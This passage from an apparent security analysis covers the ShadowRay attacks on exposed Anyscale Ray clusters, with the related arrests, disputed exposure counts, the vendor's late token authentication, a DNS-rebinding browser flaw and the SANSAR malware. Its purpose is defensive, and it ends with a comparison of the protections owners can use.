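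The two men face 14 charges between them. The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* lists unauthorised modification of data, possessing and supplying data to commit computer offences and, for the younger man, dealing with the proceeds of crime and refusing to hand over device passwords. Vicens (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*, that American prosecutors have also indicted the younger man for conspiracy to break computer-crime law and for obtaining information from a protected computer. These offences are general enough that they could cover a break-in at a Ray cluster, but no published description of the charges mentions one. The arrests do not confirm Oligo's attribution, and convictions on these charges would not necessarily confirm it either.

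The younger man was about 15 in 2020, so he is unlikely to have founded TA-NATALSTATUS, though others in the group may be older. Police took 100 terabytes of data from one address and had not finished examining it when they announced the arrests. They have not ruled out further charges.

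## How many servers were exposed and why the flaw stayed open

The attackers relied on clusters that their owners had left open to the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz report "more than 230,000" exposed Ray servers in one passage and "over 200,000" in another, up from a few thousand during Oligo's first investigation.

### What the 230,000 figure counts

Oligo's count comes from Shodan, a search engine that connects to addresses across the internet and records the responses. Oligo's growth figures are inconsistent. In one caption, Oligo calls 200,000 a tenfold increase, which implies about 20,000 servers in early 2024, but an increase from a few thousand to 230,000 would be closer to fiftyfold.

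Counts published at the time were lower than either starting point. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), from a company that also scans the internet, lists 315 exposed hosts worldwide on 28 March 2024. Oligo's researchers mentioned "around 500 IPs" that week, according to TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*. Oligo's "few thousand" may have counted machines, since one internet address can lead to a whole cluster, in which case Oligo compared machines with addresses. From the two address counts, the rise to 230,000 would be 460-fold to 730-fold in 20 months.

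Ray's use did not grow nearly that fast. Downloads rose almost tenfold in the year to October 2025, and there is no obvious reason new users would be so much more careless than old ones. Shodan and Censys may recognise Ray dashboards differently, which would explain some of the gap. Honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to study attackers, could explain much of the rest. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that some of the exposed servers are honeypots but don't estimate how many.

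Decoys have vastly outnumbered real servers in searches for other software. In *There Are Too Many Damn Honeypots*, Baines began with about 241,000 apparent servers for Confluence, a program companies use to share documents. A popular Shodan search finds these servers by a single line in their replies, which anyone building a decoy can copy. One decoy imitated three unrelated products, so it appeared in searches for all of them. Baines kept only the servers that also returned a cookie and a proper login page, then removed a large group that all gave the same supposedly unique session number, which left about 4,200. If the same share of Oligo's 230,000 servers were decoys, about 4,000 would be real. No one seems to have published a similar check for Ray, so the actual share could be very different.

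Other figures don't establish how many Ray servers were exposed. In June 2025 a pseudonymous writer, hacker_might, claimed to have found more than 184,000 Ray dashboards open without a login. That is close to Oligo's number, but it could come from the same kind of search. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reported early findings from Censys in 2026 that put exposed AI tools at more than 294,000 addresses, but that total covers many products and can't confirm a figure for Ray alone. SANS Internet Storm Center's *The strange case of Great honeypot of China* also warns that a sudden jump in Shodan's data may be a real change or an error in the service, and that outsiders often can't tell which.

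None of these figures counts compromised servers. Lumelsky and Elbaz say only that "a portion" of the exposed servers were vulnerable or already compromised, without giving a number for either group. Elbaz and Lumelsky (2026) wrote in the summary of a June 2026 conference talk that the campaign "continues to expand in scale" and cited more than 230,000 exposed endpoints, the same figure as seven months earlier. They also reported a roughly tenfold increase in observed exploitation but did not give the underlying numbers.

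### The dispute between Anyscale and Oligo

By 30 November 2023, Anyscale had fixed four of the five problems that researchers had reported in Ray. One of the four allowed a malformed web address to run code through the dashboard. Anyscale called it a bug but not a vulnerability, because anyone able to send that request could have submitted the same code as a job. The fifth problem was the missing login, which Anyscale did not consider a bug at all, because it expected owners to keep untrusted machines away from the cluster.

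Anyscale had not added a login because it feared that users would trust it too much and end up with a "facade of security". Still, it accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of protection.

The fear had some basis, because everyone who can submit jobs to a Ray cluster can run any code on it, so a login does little to protect one user from another. But the argument depends on owners without a login building a solid barrier around the cluster, and the victims of the ShadowRay campaigns had not done so. Even a simple password check would have blocked the attackers' test jobs. Anyscale itself used authentication on the clusters it hosted for customers.

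Lumelsky and Elbaz reply that users often deploy Ray without heeding the warning, and that the "disputed" label leaves them with no fixed version to install. A scanner normally checks the software on a machine against a catalogue of known flaws and prompts the owner to upgrade. Because OSV's record for CVE-2023-48022 lists only two versions, both from 2023, and no fix, an owner running a 2024 release could get no warning even if their cluster accepted jobs from anyone. Some owners' security teams may not know they have Ray. According to Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026), AI teams often install it as a Python package or inside a container, where ordinary software inventories can miss it.

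Oligo and Anyscale, Ray's maker, agree about more than their language suggests. Oligo's Lumelsky and Elbaz write that Ray's behaviour is safe in a trusted environment and that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed", and Anyscale never denied that strangers could take over an open cluster. The companies disagree about whether Anyscale should protect owners who make the predictable mistake of leaving a cluster open. Oligo has the better case, because attackers kept finding open clusters even though the warning was in Ray's documentation throughout. Adding a login was still more work than an ordinary patch, because every machine and user in a cluster needs the same secret, and existing installations stop working if one of them lacks it.

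### A login that was off by default

*Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced the promised login on Anyscale's blog on 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo published its report. Anyscale released it in Ray 2.52.0 on 26 November, almost exactly two years after promising it. Oligo's report is unlikely to have prompted the work, because the change affected nearly every part of Ray and would have taken much longer than a few days.

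When token authentication is on, the cluster's owner gives every node and user a secret string. Ray attaches the string to their requests and rejects any request without it. A stranger who finds port 8265 open can still connect but can't submit a job.

Saglam wrote that the token would ship as "an opt-out", which would mean it was on by default, but owners had to turn it on themselves. "Opt-out" was probably a slip, because Saglam wrote in the same post that the token would become the default in future releases.

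On the day of the release, the security company VulnCheck filed the default setting as a new vulnerability, CVE-2025-34351. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and credits the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh. VulnCheck withdrew the entry on 2 December at the request of MITRE, which oversees such decisions. According to NVD, the entry was withdrawn because the setting was not a vulnerability under the vendor's security model and because the entry conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

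The second reason is reasonable, since both entries describe the same open interface. The first reason gives software makers considerable power to decide what counts as a flaw in their own products. The withdrawal left the older entry as the only record of the problem. NVD now notes in that entry's description that users of version 2.52.0 and later can choose token authentication, but it still doesn't list those versions as affected when the token is off.

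The default began to change in the second half of 2026. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) still described the token as optional on 19 August. According to Ray's November documentation, version 2.59 turns it on for local clusters, creating a token automatically when a Python script starts a new cluster on one machine. But if an engineer starts the head node by hand on a machine that has no token, Ray prints a warning and starts without a login. Engineers who build their own multi-machine clusters often start them this way, so 2.59 leaves many of the clusters at issue here unprotected.

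Version 2.61 is meant to close the gap by requiring authentication by default. According to Ray's documentation, a head node without a token will not start unless the owner has explicitly switched authentication off. Ray's tool for launching clusters on cloud machines will create the token and copy it to every node. In mid-November 2026, the documentation still told users to prepare before upgrading to 2.61, which suggests it had not yet been released. Clusters on older versions will not get the new default until their owners upgrade.

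### An attack through the browser

Version 2.52.0 also fixed a separate flaw, CVE-2025-62593, that could affect developers who had followed Anyscale's advice. Even if their copy of Ray accepted connections only from their own laptop, a malicious web page could reach it by making the browser on that laptop send it a request.

To prevent this, Ray refused requests that appeared to come from a browser. It checked whether a label called the User-Agent began with "Mozilla", as it normally does in browsers. Saglam explains that scripts on a web page can change this label in Firefox and Safari, but not in Chrome. The attacker also used a trick called DNS rebinding to get past the browser's restrictions on one site communicating with another. The malicious site's name first leads to the attacker's server, then to the victim's own machine. Because the name stays the same, the browser lets the page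 send commands to Ray. The developer only has to visit the page or receive a malicious advertisement. OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4.

On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Federal agencies had until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. Field Effect writes that the operators of RondoDox, a botnet for denial-of-service attacks, reportedly began using the flaw within days of its publication. Field Effect doesn't say whether they used malicious web pages or sent requests directly to open clusters. The second method would not need the browser flaw, because open clusters don't require a login.

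CVE-2023-48022 was apparently not on CISA's list in June 2026, since its NVD page showed no notice of a listing at the time. It may have been left off because a CISA listing sets a deadline for fixing a flaw, and this one has no fixed version. A lack of attacks is unlikely to be the reason. An agency that upgraded to Ray 2.52.0 in August would have closed the browser flaw, but its Jobs API would still have been unprotected unless it also turned on token authentication.

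The browser fix was also incomplete. NVD's *CVE-2026-27482 Detail* describes a flaw in versions up to 2.53.0: Ray blocked browser requests to submit or change something, but not requests to delete something. A malicious page could delete jobs or shut down Serve, the part of Ray that makes AI models available to users.

### SANSAR, October 2026

In Elastic Security Labs' October 2026 case, intruders got in through an exposed Ray job agent, gained root access and installed a toolkit named SANSAR. According to The Hacker News, SANSAR receives commands over Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and can run separate cryptocurrency miners for CPUs and GPUs. It can also flood a chosen address with connection requests.

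SANSAR would be harder to remove than the ShadowRay 2.0 malware. The intruders hid its files and processes with a rootkit, which they stored in the machine's boot image so it could reload at every restart. They also installed a backdoor that looks up its control server's address in a smart contract, a program stored on the Ethereum blockchain, which no hosting company can delete the way GitLab could delete IronErn440's scripts. The Hacker News describes one chain of attack and gives no number of victims, so the case shows that attackers still broke in through exposed Ray systems, but not how often.

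Closing the dashboard's port may not protect the job agent. Aikido (2025) reports that before version 2.50.0, Ray's agents and other internal services listened on every network address a machine had. An owner who kept the dashboard private could still have exposed an agent if the firewall allowed traffic to the agent's port. It is unclear which version the SANSAR victim was running.

### What each defence stops

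Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend a trusted network, firewall rules, a login in front of the dashboard and Anyscale's port checker. The token has since become another option. They protect against different things:

| Defence | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Private network | Direct connections from the internet | An attacker on a machine inside the network, or a malicious page in a browser there |
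| Firewall | Connections from addresses the owner has not approved | Traffic to any port the rules leave open, and often outgoing reverse shells |
| Authenticating proxy | Requests through the proxy from people without a login | Requests that reach Ray's own port directly |
| Token | Requests without the secret, including those from a malicious web page | Anyone who steals the token, or who already controls a user's machine |
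| Port checker | Nothing by itself; it warns the owner about open ports | Every attack, until the owner acts on the warning |

Anyscale's port checker doesn't check anyone's identity, although TechTarget called it an "authentication tool". For 20 months after Anyscale released the checker, Ray still had no built-in login that owners could turn on if they found an open port.

According to Ray's documentation, the token travels unencrypted over an ordinary web connection, so someone who can watch the traffic can copy it. The token also never expires, and Ray stores it as plain text in a file. An encrypted tunnel or proxy protects the token on the way to the cluster, and strict file permissions make it harder for other users of the same machine to read it.

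Saglam now describes isolation and authentication as "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other". This is a change of emphasis from 2023, when Anyscale worried that a login might make users careless about isolation. The new advice is better because owners sometimes open the wrong port, and a token would still stop a stranger from running a job. Neither control removes an intruder already inside. After an attack like SANSAR, the owner would have to rebuild the machines from clean images and replace every password and key the intruder could have read.
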